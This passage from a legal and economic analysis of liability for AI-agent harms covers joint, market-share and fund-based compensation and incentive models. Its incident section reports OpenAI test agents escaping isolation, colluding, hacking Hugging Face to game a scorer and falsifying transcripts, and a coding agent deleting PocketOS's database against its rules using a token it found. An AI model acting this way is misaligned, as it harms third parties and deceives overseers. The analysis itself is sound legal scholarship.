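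Treating companies as a unit can change the result in the erased-records case. If the developer and deployer form a unit, the supplier can add the 30% chance that someone at the deployer ordered the deletion to the 30% chance that the agent acted unprompted or on planted text. The total is 60%, which is more likely than not. The supplier could then collect the full million from either company without showing which one was at fault.

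That works only if the companies would be liable under both explanations. If half of the last 30% involved careful companies and an agent with no defect, the total would fall to 45% and the supplier would lose. The developer will also argue that it resembles the internet provider, especially if the deployer can switch to a rival model by changing a setting. A deployer that advertises the developer's name and builds its tools around one model looks much more like part of a unit.

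### The model product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would also make companies along the supply chain jointly and severally liable. It covers general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they operated without meaningful human control. A purchasing agent running on such a model would fall under the bill even if it only erased some records.

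The bill treats as manufacturers both the model's own developer and any other frontier developer that contributed to the model, including one that built the base model or released the weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run the model). A developer can avoid liability if it proves that somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training the model further for a particular use, doesn't count as such an alteration.

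A court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the harmful act. A stop button may not help the developer's defense if the agent can empty a database before anyone can press it. The court would also consider testing and safeguards against planted instructions. If the developer can't produce the records the bill requires it to keep for six years, the court may hold that against the developer.

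The bill helps less with missing proof than it appears to. It makes a company jointly liable only if the model was defective and the company's own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. A victim who knows that either the developer or the deployer caused the deletion, but not which, would still lack proof of causation, a gap that the European expert group's rule would fill.

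Joint liability helps most when the victim has proved its case against several companies and one of them can't pay. Courts would set each company's final share based on how much it contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how closely its actions were connected to the harm. Lior similarly told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

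The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, says liability "only falls on frontier AI developers". But the bill's text also allows joint liability for deployers, which it defines as anyone who uses, operates or integrates a frontier model, even for their own purposes. In theory, a shopper whose reckless instruction helped cause a $1,000,000 loss could owe the whole amount.

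### Blasting caps and a common danger

A victim who doesn't know whose product caused the harm can't tell which supply chain to hold liable. That was the problem in one of the two cases Weinstein decided in *Hall*. Between 1955 and 1959, blasting caps, small devices that set off dynamite, injured 13 children in ten states. The explosion often destroyed the markings that would have identified the cap's maker. The families sued the six manufacturers that made up virtually the entire American industry, along with their trade association.

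The families said that the companies knew from the association's statistics that children were getting hurt, considered printing a warning on each cap, decided against it, and lobbied against laws that would have required one. Weinstein held that such facts could show joint control of the risk. If the families could also prove that each company had breached its duty of care and that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that a particular cap wasn't its own.

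Weinstein was only deciding whether the case could continue, so his ruling didn't make anyone pay. He also warned that a rule suitable for five or ten producers might be unreasonable for an industry of thousands.

There are few enough leading AI developers to make the comparison with *Hall* useful, and several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety. But membership alone shouldn't be enough to establish joint liability. In *Hall*, the families claimed that the companies had jointly decided against a particular warning. A comparable case would need evidence that AI developers had agreed to leave out a particular safeguard, such as a reliable way to identify their agents.

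Developers might object that the rule would discourage them from sharing information about accidents. Weinstein answered that joint liability isn't a punishment for setting up industry institutions. A company's lawyers might still advise it to avoid meetings that could make it liable for a competitor's product.

### Market shares in *Sindell*

The Supreme Court of California went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a 4–3 decision written by Justice Stanley Mosk. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages. Sindell later developed a tumor, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and so many years had passed that she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother.

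The court refused to apply *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, because most of the possible culprits weren't in court. It also refused to apply *Hall* because there were too many manufacturers, they hadn't delegated safety decisions to a trade association, and the government had largely set the standards they followed.

Mosk divided the loss by market share. The victim must sue enough companies to cover a substantial share of the market. Each company then pays its share of the damages unless it proves that it couldn't have made the drug that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

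The court didn't say how large a substantial share must be, but in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) it held that one company's 10% of national sales was not enough on its own.

### Three models and one untraceable agent

Suppose an AI agent erases $1,000,000 worth of a supplier's records and disappears. Investigators establish from its behavior that it ran on one of three models, A, B or C, but can't tell which. Purchasing agents run on A 50% of the time, on B 30% and on C 20%. The table shows what each developer would owe if *Sindell* applied, and how the division changes if C is more dangerous than the others.

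| Model | Market share | Payment by market share | Payment if C causes harm six times as often per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| B | 30% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| C | 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 |

The last column divides the loss by each model's likely share of the accidents. Of every 100 agents, 50 run on A, 30 on B and 20 on C. Counting each agent on C six times gives a total of 200 units of risk, 120 of them from C. Dividing the loss by market share instead would charge C's developer only a third of what its model probably costs victims, and A's developer twice what it should pay.

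Market-share liability suited the DES cases because every company used the same formula. AI models differ in their training and safeguards, and even two agents on the same model can have very different permissions. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected market-share liability for lead paint, partly because different lead pigments weren't equally toxic. A developer could make a similar argument about AI models.

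Courts could instead divide the loss by risk if they had reliable accident rates. The expert group mentions such a rule in the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules drafted by scholars. Under that rule, each possible culprit pays according to the likelihood that it caused the harm. But if C really is six times as dangerous, C is 60% likely to have been responsible, and the supplier could use ordinary rules of proof to claim the full million from C's developer alone.

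The court would also have to define the market. *Sindell* counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages, so the equivalent here would be agents that can enter suppliers' systems. Paid subscriptions would be a poor measure of market share, because a popular model may be used mostly for homework.

Even when it divides the damages correctly, market-share liability replaces only the evidence of which product caused the harm. The supplier must still show that all three developers sold a defective model or were careless. The rule also makes developers pay for an accident that an unknown deployer may have caused by giving the agent too much access.

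### When the model has no solvent supplier

Suppose C is an open-weight model and the company that released it has gone bankrupt. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California court held that each company owes only its own market share, so the supplier would collect $800,000 from the developers of A and B and bear the other $200,000 itself.

The victim in *Brown* had suggested increasing the other companies' shares to cover such gaps. The developer of A would then pay $625,000 and the developer of B $375,000. Mosk rejected the idea because it would make companies pay for drugs that others had made, which the market-share rule was supposed to avoid.

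The gap could easily grow beyond 20%. If A runs only on its developer's servers, A's developer may be able to search its records, show that no agent on A contacted the supplier that day, and leave the case. If the court then recalculated the shares, B's developer would owe $600,000 and the other $400,000 would be uncollectable. If B's developer also cleared itself, only C would remain, and the supplier would get nothing.

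Measuring C's share would also be difficult. There may be no record of how many copies of an open model are running, and a download count doesn't distinguish a student experimenting from a company running 1,000 agents. People who want to avoid detection may prefer a model they can run themselves, so C's share of untraceable accidents could be much larger than its share of all agents.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

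Legislatures can avoid these calculations by deciding before an accident who will contribute. In many countries, the law channels liability for nuclear accidents to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to find out whether a supplier's valve or the operator's staff caused a leak. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves a similar result by having the operator's insurance also cover suppliers and anyone else who may be liable.

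Since January 2024, operators of large reactors have had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in installments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, that adds roughly $15 billion. Apart from a small surcharge, liability ends when this money runs out, and Congress must then consider what else to do.

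The industry has never needed the shared layer. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all within the plant's own coverage.

A similar system for AI agents could require each deployer to carry insurance that also covers its developer and users. In the erased-records case, the supplier would claim against the deployer's policy, and the companies could argue about blame afterwards. For larger losses, the leading developers could form a pool. Five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that reactor operators provide.

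Regulators know where every nuclear reactor is and who runs it, and an operator can't start one without a license. But agents on open models can run almost anywhere, and channeling liability to the deployer wouldn't help a victim who can't find the deployer.

### Funds for victims of untraced drivers

Hit-and-run accidents are a closer match for harm caused by untraceable agents. The EU's Motor Insurance Directive requires each country to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau funds this compensation with a levy on insurers, who pass the cost on to drivers through premiums.

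The body must pay at least up to the minimum amount of compulsory car insurance. Since December 2023, countries have been able to set that minimum for injuries at €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident, and the minimum for property damage has been €1.3 million per accident. But countries may refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the body has also paid for significant injuries in the same accident. Otherwise, drivers who damaged their own cars could blame an unidentified vehicle.

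A fund for AI agents would be vulnerable to the same kind of fraud, since a company could erase its own records and blame an unknown agent. The fund would need evidence that an outside agent had entered the system, such as the supplier's access logs.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended such funds wherever a country makes insurance compulsory for a digital technology, and suggested that the motor directive could serve as a model. It also suggested treating people who suffer serious physical injuries from cybercrime like victims of violent crime. That wouldn't cover the supplier, who lost only data and sales.

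A fund could pay victims without any evidence about which model the agent used, and even if the model's developer was bankrupt. The 100,000 deployments in the first Bayes calculation cause 380 harmful incidents a year. If a tenth of these incidents were untraceable and each cost $1,000,000, the fund would need $38 million a year, or $380 per deployment. Deployers who hid from the victims would probably hide from the levy too, so the others would have to pay slightly more.

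Vladeck points to an American fund, financed by a tax on vaccine sales, that compensates children injured by certain vaccines. A tax on developers' sales would be easier to collect than a levy on 100,000 deployers, although it would collect nothing from free models.

### Should careful companies pay for careless ones?

Sharing losses makes some companies pay for accidents they had nothing to do with. In the three-model example, C's developer owes $200,000 even though it is 80% likely that the agent ran on another model. Justice Frank Richardson made this objection in his dissent in *Sindell*, because the ruling could make a company pay even if it very probably played no part in the injury. He also accused the majority of choosing defendants for their wealth.

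Mosk replied that, over many cases, each company's payments should roughly match the harm it caused. If 100 untraceable agents each cause a $1,000,000 loss, C's developer pays $20 million, which roughly matches the harm from the 20 or so agents that ran on C. Payments match harm this closely only if the models are equally dangerous. If C is six times as dangerous as the other models, about 60 of the agents will have run on it, and the developers of the safer models will pay for about $40 million of the harm those agents caused.

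The levy in the fund example has a similar effect. Careful deployments cause an average of $200 a year in untraceable losses, while careless ones cause $2,000, and both pay $380. The fund could charge less to companies with better safety records, as car insurers do, but an untraceable accident doesn't appear on anyone's record. (A flat charge may also weaken each company's incentive to take care.)

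Mosk's other reply was that negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the loss. This is persuasive in *Hall* and *Sindell*, where the victims still had to prove that each company had done something wrong. It doesn't justify Vladeck's proposal or a levy, both of which can charge companies that took every reasonable precaution. Defenders of those rules have to rely on Calabresi's and Keating's arguments that the loss is a normal cost of the business and that the companies profit from the activity that caused it.

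Companies in the same supply chain have less reason than competitors to object to shared liability, because they can agree in advance how to divide losses. The European expert group relies on such agreements. The Future of Life Institute would restrict them by voiding clauses that make others in the chain cover a frontier developer's liability, because it believes developers use these clauses to push losses onto smaller companies. Competing developers normally have no contract with one another, so the maker of a safer model can't bargain with a careless rival over who pays.

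## Two incidents of 2026 judged under each rule

Two incidents of 2026 show how the rules might apply to real facts. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so the dispute is over whether it was at fault and whether the agents' acts count as its own. In April, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Four companies were involved, and the difficulty is dividing the loss among them. No court has decided who pays in either case, so the answers below are analysis rather than settled law.

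### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

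Mistakes in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended. These agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method. As METR understands it, OpenAI never switched on such a check.

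The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than most victims will see. Still, some activity was missing, unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. But the transcripts show agents joining the attack even though their reasoning described it as outside their task. Nobody ordered the attack, so a lost log does not explain the missing authorization.

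Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the agents' records to researchers and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He didn't announce a lawsuit.

### Two lawsuits, neither of them by Hugging Face

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing them "to be accessed".

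LASST brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy.

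LASST is seeking injunctions, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's systems without authorization, whether directly or through agents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit".

LASST may have the most trouble with the word "knowingly". It relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but that law only removes a defense, and LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's own harm is lost staff time rather than a hacked server.

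LASST's evidence of OpenAI's knowledge comes from the weeks before the attack. LASST alleges in its complaint that agents took control of an internal software service on June 26, and that OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later. The agents soon had a new message board. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. Even if that's true, knowing that agents escape their limits is not quite the same as knowing that they will enter another company's computers, and the court will have to decide how specific the knowledge must be.

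California sued on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

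Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties, and give up any profits from the risky practices. Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December, and neither would compensate Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which go to public funds. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $1.75 million.

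### Whether an agent's act is the company's act

LASST's central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the law was unclear on whether the agents were separate entities or an extension of the company. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, likewise found that nobody could yet say who is liable when no human told the agent to act.

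Nobody can sue an agent, so OpenAI would gain little by calling its agents separate entities. The harder issue is how hacking law, which requires intent, applies if no human at OpenAI knew about the attack or meant it to happen.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised the same uncertainty with investors, warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies list risks in securities filings partly to protect themselves if the risks come true, so the warning is not an admission that Anthropic would have to pay for anything its agents do.

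Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. In September he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. His warning indicates how the commission may enforce its rules against unfair and deceptive practices, but it doesn't bind a court hearing a claim for damages.

### Who would probably pay Hugging Face

If Hugging Face sued for its losses, OpenAI would be the obvious defendant under every rule, but whether it would have to pay varies a good deal from rule to rule.

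An ordinary negligence claim by Hugging Face looks strong because OpenAI restarted the tests two days after shutting down a service that its agents had taken over. Since Hugging Face could point to that specific careless step, it would hardly need res ipsa loquitur. If it did, nobody could dispute who had control, and Hugging Face would cite the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI could answer, much as Pusateri did, that every lab has this problem, which would suggest that it happens to careful companies too. OpenAI would probably lose that argument because of the restart.

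Hugging Face would still have to persuade the court to award negligence damages for a financial loss. It could avoid this by suing under California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a hacked system claim compensation, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed. But then Hugging Face, like LASST, would have to prove knowledge.

A presumption of authorization wouldn't help Hugging Face. Nobody had given the agents the credentials they used, so a court couldn't presume permission from the handover of a login. If the court presumed more broadly that OpenAI had ordered the attack, OpenAI could use the transcripts to rebut the presumption, and Hugging Face would bear the loss.

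A presumption of carelessness would help Hugging Face much more, because OpenAI would have to justify the restart and would probably end up paying. Hugging Face wouldn't need a presumption of causation, since nobody disputes whose agents broke in. It couldn't use the European presumptions of defect because it's a company.

The falsified transcripts raise an odd problem under Rule 37(e), whose harshest remedy depends on a party's intent. The agents altered the records to fool a scorer, and no court has said whether a company's own agents can supply the intent that the rule requires. (The alterations METR saw were small, so the case probably wouldn't depend on them.)

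Under vicarious liability, the court would first have to judge the break-in as if a human employee had done it. OpenAI is clearly the employer, but it's less clear that the attack was within the scope of the agents' work. If that depends on the agents' purpose, the case could go either way, because they were trying to score well on OpenAI's test, but by means that would have made the score worthless to OpenAI. Under *Bushey*, OpenAI would probably have to pay, because a company that has hundreds of agents practice hacking, without the filters it uses on released models, can expect some of them to hack the wrong target.

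Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits this case better than it fits a purchasing agent, because few companies run such tests. But it covers physical harm, and no one has reported that Hugging Face suffered any. Product liability also fits badly, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them. Representative Trahan's draft bill would probably make OpenAI pay if Congress passed it.

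Enterprise liability in its first sense also points to OpenAI, because break-ins are a typical risk of testing agents that hack. The sense that treats a supply chain as a unit doesn't apply, because there is no supply chain here. OpenAI could try to shift part of the blame to the benchmark's makers, whose impossible tasks led many of the agents to cheat. That seems unlikely to succeed, because the makers didn't control the network the agents escaped from.

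### The deleted PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor's AI coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It stored its data with the cloud provider Railway.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found a token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

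PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old backup. The missing data was later recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, so the lasting loss probably comes from disrupted business and emergency work.

Nobody authorized this deletion, and in this case there is some positive evidence of that. Crane says the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that "you never asked me to delete anything". The Verge cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The written rules and the original task would be better evidence than the agent's later explanation.

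Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and they failed. Railway deleted live data without asking for confirmation, issued tokens with no limits on what they could do, and kept backups in the same place as the data. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later post and said PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway later announced a recovery and a change that delays deletions. Crane's post contains no reply from Cursor or Anthropic, but it quotes Cursor's documentation, which says the guardrails "can stop" harmful commands. Cursor would probably argue that this wording doesn't promise to stop all of them.

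PocketOS may share the blame. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the incident partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. Crane instead says that PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and that Railway never warned that the token could also delete databases. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere.

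### Dividing the PocketOS loss

Anthropic was the developer. Cursor and PocketOS shared the deployer's role, since Cursor built the agent and PocketOS ran it on its own files. PocketOS was also the user. Railway had none of these roles, but it owned the system where the deletion took place.

Causation is clearer here than in the erased-records case. The deletion required the agent's decision, its access to a token, and that token's permission to delete the volume. Because all the lapses combined to cause the loss, PocketOS wouldn't need the *Summers* rule, and a court would instead divide the loss by fault. If PocketOS had lost $100,000 and a jury assigned 50% of the fault to Railway, 20% to Cursor and 30% to PocketOS, PocketOS could recover $70,000.

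The rental companies lost business too, and they had no part in choosing the agent or storing the token. The table gives the probable result for PocketOS and for the rental companies.

| Rule | What the victim would have to prove | Who would probably pay PocketOS | Who would probably pay the rental companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with or without res ipsa loquitur | A careless step that caused a loss the law compensates | Railway and perhaps Cursor, minus PocketOS's share | PocketOS, perhaps with Railway |
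| Presumption from supplied credentials | That someone gave the agent the token | Nobody, because the agent found it | Nobody |
| European presumptions of defect | Damage that the directive covers | Nobody, because companies can't claim | Nobody |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong within the agent's work, and who its employer was | Cursor, if it counts as an employer | PocketOS |
| Strict product liability | A defect, and more than a financial loss | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
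| Trahan's draft bill | That a developer's agent caused the harm | Anthropic, or Cursor if it counts as the developer | The same |
| Enterprise liability for linked companies | That the companies formed a unit and some part of it triggered liability | Perhaps Cursor and Anthropic jointly | The same |

The outcomes under negligence depend on the parties' contracts. PocketOS was a customer of both Railway and Cursor, so a court might decide that their terms of service govern its financial loss. The rental companies would face the same difficulty in a claim against PocketOS. Cooper's remark would help PocketOS against Railway, because a party's own statement can be evidence against it. A presumption of carelessness would help most against Cursor, because the evidence of how it tested the guardrails is presumably in its own files.

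Vicarious liability helps the rental companies claim against PocketOS. The agent was trying to finish the job PocketOS had given it, so the deletion was probably within the scope of its work. To claim against Cursor, PocketOS would have to argue that Cursor had supplied the agent much as the harbor authority supplied its crane driver, and still controlled how it worked. Cursor would reply that PocketOS set the task and left the token in its files.

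Joint liability for linked companies is uncertain here because Cursor offers several models. Crane stresses that PocketOS had picked the most expensive one, which suggests that Cursor and Claude are separable. Railway is even harder to treat as part of the same unit. The day before the deletion, it had promoted a service for connecting AI agents, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's ordinary interface, which any customer's program could use.

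## Effects on how much care each party takes and how much agents are used

Cursor, Railway and PocketOS could each have taken a precaution that would have saved PocketOS's database. The default liability rule affects whether companies take such precautions, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take more care with each agent or run fewer of them.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

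Economists usually define carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, in which Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the attendant had left the day before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

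Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is careless if B < PL. Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

Economists usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time, so P is how much that precaution lowers the probability of harm. (Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different from the modern one.) Suppose each party in the erased-records case, where the supplier loses $1,000,000, has one precaution available.

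| Party | Possible precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly risk | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More training and testing against destructive acts | $5,000 | 1 percentage point | $10,000 |
| Deployer | Permissions that exclude deletion | $3,000 | 0.6 points | $6,000 |
| User | Checking the agent's plan before it starts | $1,000 | 0.2 points | $2,000 |

Each of the three precautions prevents twice as much expected harm as it costs, so the Hand formula requires all of them. Together they cost $9,000 a year and leave a 0.2% risk, which is an expected loss of $2,000. The total is $11,000, compared with $20,000 if nobody takes care. The formula wouldn't require another $1,500 precaution that only halved the remaining risk, because it would reduce the expected loss by just $1,000.

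### Negligence when carelessness is hard to prove

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model. An injurer spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h occurs with probability p(x). The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a lone injurer pays both and therefore chooses that level. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard of care pays only x. It also chooses the best level, provided the court sets the standard correctly and can tell who met it.

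A negligence rule can give each party a reason to be careful even when several parties affect the risk. If the deployer and the user were careful, a careless developer has to pay for the whole loss. Its carelessness raises the yearly risk from 0.2% to 1.2%, so it can expect to pay $12,000 a year, more than the $5,000 that care costs.

That calculation assumes the supplier can always prove the carelessness. If the supplier can prove it only some of the time, the developer multiplies the $12,000 by the chance of proof and takes care only if the result is more than $5,000. The chance of proof therefore has to be at least 42%. The threshold for the deployer is about 38%, because its carelessness alone would cause an expected loss of $8,000. The threshold for the user is 25%.

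If the supplier could prove the developer's carelessness in only 30% of cases, the developer would expect to pay $3,600 for being careless and would save money by skipping the precaution. A gap in an agent's log leaves one supplier without compensation, and developers who expect such gaps also have less reason to prevent the next deletion.

A presumption of carelessness can raise the chance of proof above 42%. Suppose it makes a careless developer lose 80% of the time, but also makes a careful one lose 20% of the time because its evidence is incomplete. Carelessness then costs the developer $9,600 a year, while care costs $5,400, which is the $5,000 precaution plus a 20% chance of paying the remaining $2,000 of expected loss. The developer therefore takes care, even though the court sometimes wrongly holds careful developers liable.

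A company that loses in court can also lose customers. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the risk of reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than damages do. If a finding of carelessness cost the developer another $1,000,000 in lost business, the developer would take care once the chance of proof reached 21%. Strict liability may harm the developer's reputation less, since a court can order payment without finding that anyone did anything wrong.

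Shavell also notes that, under negligence, a court can only require care that it can observe. It can check whether a deployer tested its agent, but not how attentively an engineer read the results. Strict liability still gives the deployer a reason to make sure the engineer reads them properly, because fewer accidents mean lower payments. Shavell adds that under negligence, uncertainty about what courts will decide can lead to too much care. A deployer might make a manager approve every $5 order, mainly to have evidence of care to show a jury.

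### Strict liability on one party or on all three

Under strict liability, how much care each party takes depends heavily on which party is liable. If only the developer is liable, it takes care because a $5,000 precaution reduces its expected payments by $10,000. The deployer and user pay nothing whatever they do, so they stop taking care. The yearly total is $15,000, including $5,000 for the precaution and $10,000 in expected losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one from liability encourages it to spend too little on prevention.

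Dividing the loss equally makes things worse. The developer would spend $5,000 on its precaution to save about $3,333, a third of the $10,000 reduction in the loss. The deployer would spend $3,000 to save $2,000, and the user $1,000 to save $667. Nobody takes care, and the total is $20,000. The supplier is compensated, but agents erase records as often as they would if no one had to pay.

| Rule | Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Yearly total |
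|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier bears the loss | Nobody | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence, with carelessness proved often enough | All three | $9,000 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict liability for the deployer | Deployer | $3,000 | $14,000 | $17,000 |
| Strict liability for the user | User | $1,000 | $18,000 | $19,000 |
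| Strict liability in equal thirds | Nobody | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Shavell explains that parties who act independently take the right amount of care only if each faces the whole loss, which is impossible if their payments add up to that loss. In this example, a party gains from taking precautions only if it bears more than half of the loss. Even an equal split, as between the two companies in *Viasystems*, would leave the developer and deployer only breaking even on their precautions.

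The table also covers some other default rules. A presumption that makes the deployer pay because it gave the agent a login has much the same effect as strict liability for the deployer, and so does vicarious liability if the court treats every wrongful deletion as part of the agent's work. A presumption of carelessness that nobody can rebut could be worse. If a court applied it to all three parties and split the loss equally, each would pay a third however careful it had been, and none would have enough reason to take care.

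*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit-trail requirements push deployers to spend more on checking their agents, because they make deployers bear more of the cost of harm. The equal-thirds result shows that the size of each deployer's share also matters. The paper also points out that one deployer's checks produce tools and safety knowledge that others can use. Even a deployer that pays for all the harm it causes may check too little, because it gets only a small part of the benefit of its checks.

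If one company fills all three roles, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, it can't leave precautions to anyone else, so strict liability would give it a reason to take all three precautions. That would bring the total down to $11,000. Separate companies could achieve the same result by contract.

Otherwise, a liable deployer has to rely on the developer's commercial interest in selling a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this situation with one model provider and several competing businesses that pay to use its model. Only the businesses bear the cost of safety accidents. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety before it negotiates its fees, so it may get back only part of the savings its spending creates and may therefore spend too little.

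In the erased-records case, the developer's $5,000 precaution saves a strictly liable deployer $10,000 a year. The developer won't take the precaution if it can recover only 40% of that saving ($4,000) through higher fees, but it will if it can recover 60% ($6,000). Tsoy finds that making the provider liable has a similar outcome. The model covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, and it counts accidents only by what they cost the businesses. A deployer that doesn't have to compensate a stranger has little reason to pay the developer to protect that stranger.

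### Combining strict liability with a comparative-fault defence

A comparative-fault defence could restore the deployer's and user's reasons to take care. The developer, careless or not, would still have to pay the supplier, but it could make a careless deployer or user bear a share of the loss.

Suppose the court charges a careless party with the whole loss when the other two were careful. The deployer then takes its $3,000 precaution because skipping it would mean an expected loss of $8,000, and the user takes its $1,000 precaution because skipping it would mean an expected loss of $4,000. The developer pays $7,000 a year if it also takes care (its $5,000 precaution plus the remaining $2,000 of expected loss) and $12,000 if it doesn't. All three parties therefore take precautions again, and the total cost of precautions and expected loss is $11,000 a year.

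The result changes if courts charge careless parties less or can't identify them. If a careless deployer is responsible for 50% of the loss, and the developer can prove the carelessness 80% of the time, the deployer expects to pay $3,200, which is just enough to make it take care. If the chance of proof falls to 70%, the deployer expects to pay $2,800 and won't take care. Missing evidence still weakens the rule, but the supplier has already received its money, and the developer has to find the proof. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have records of the instructions given to the deployer's agent.

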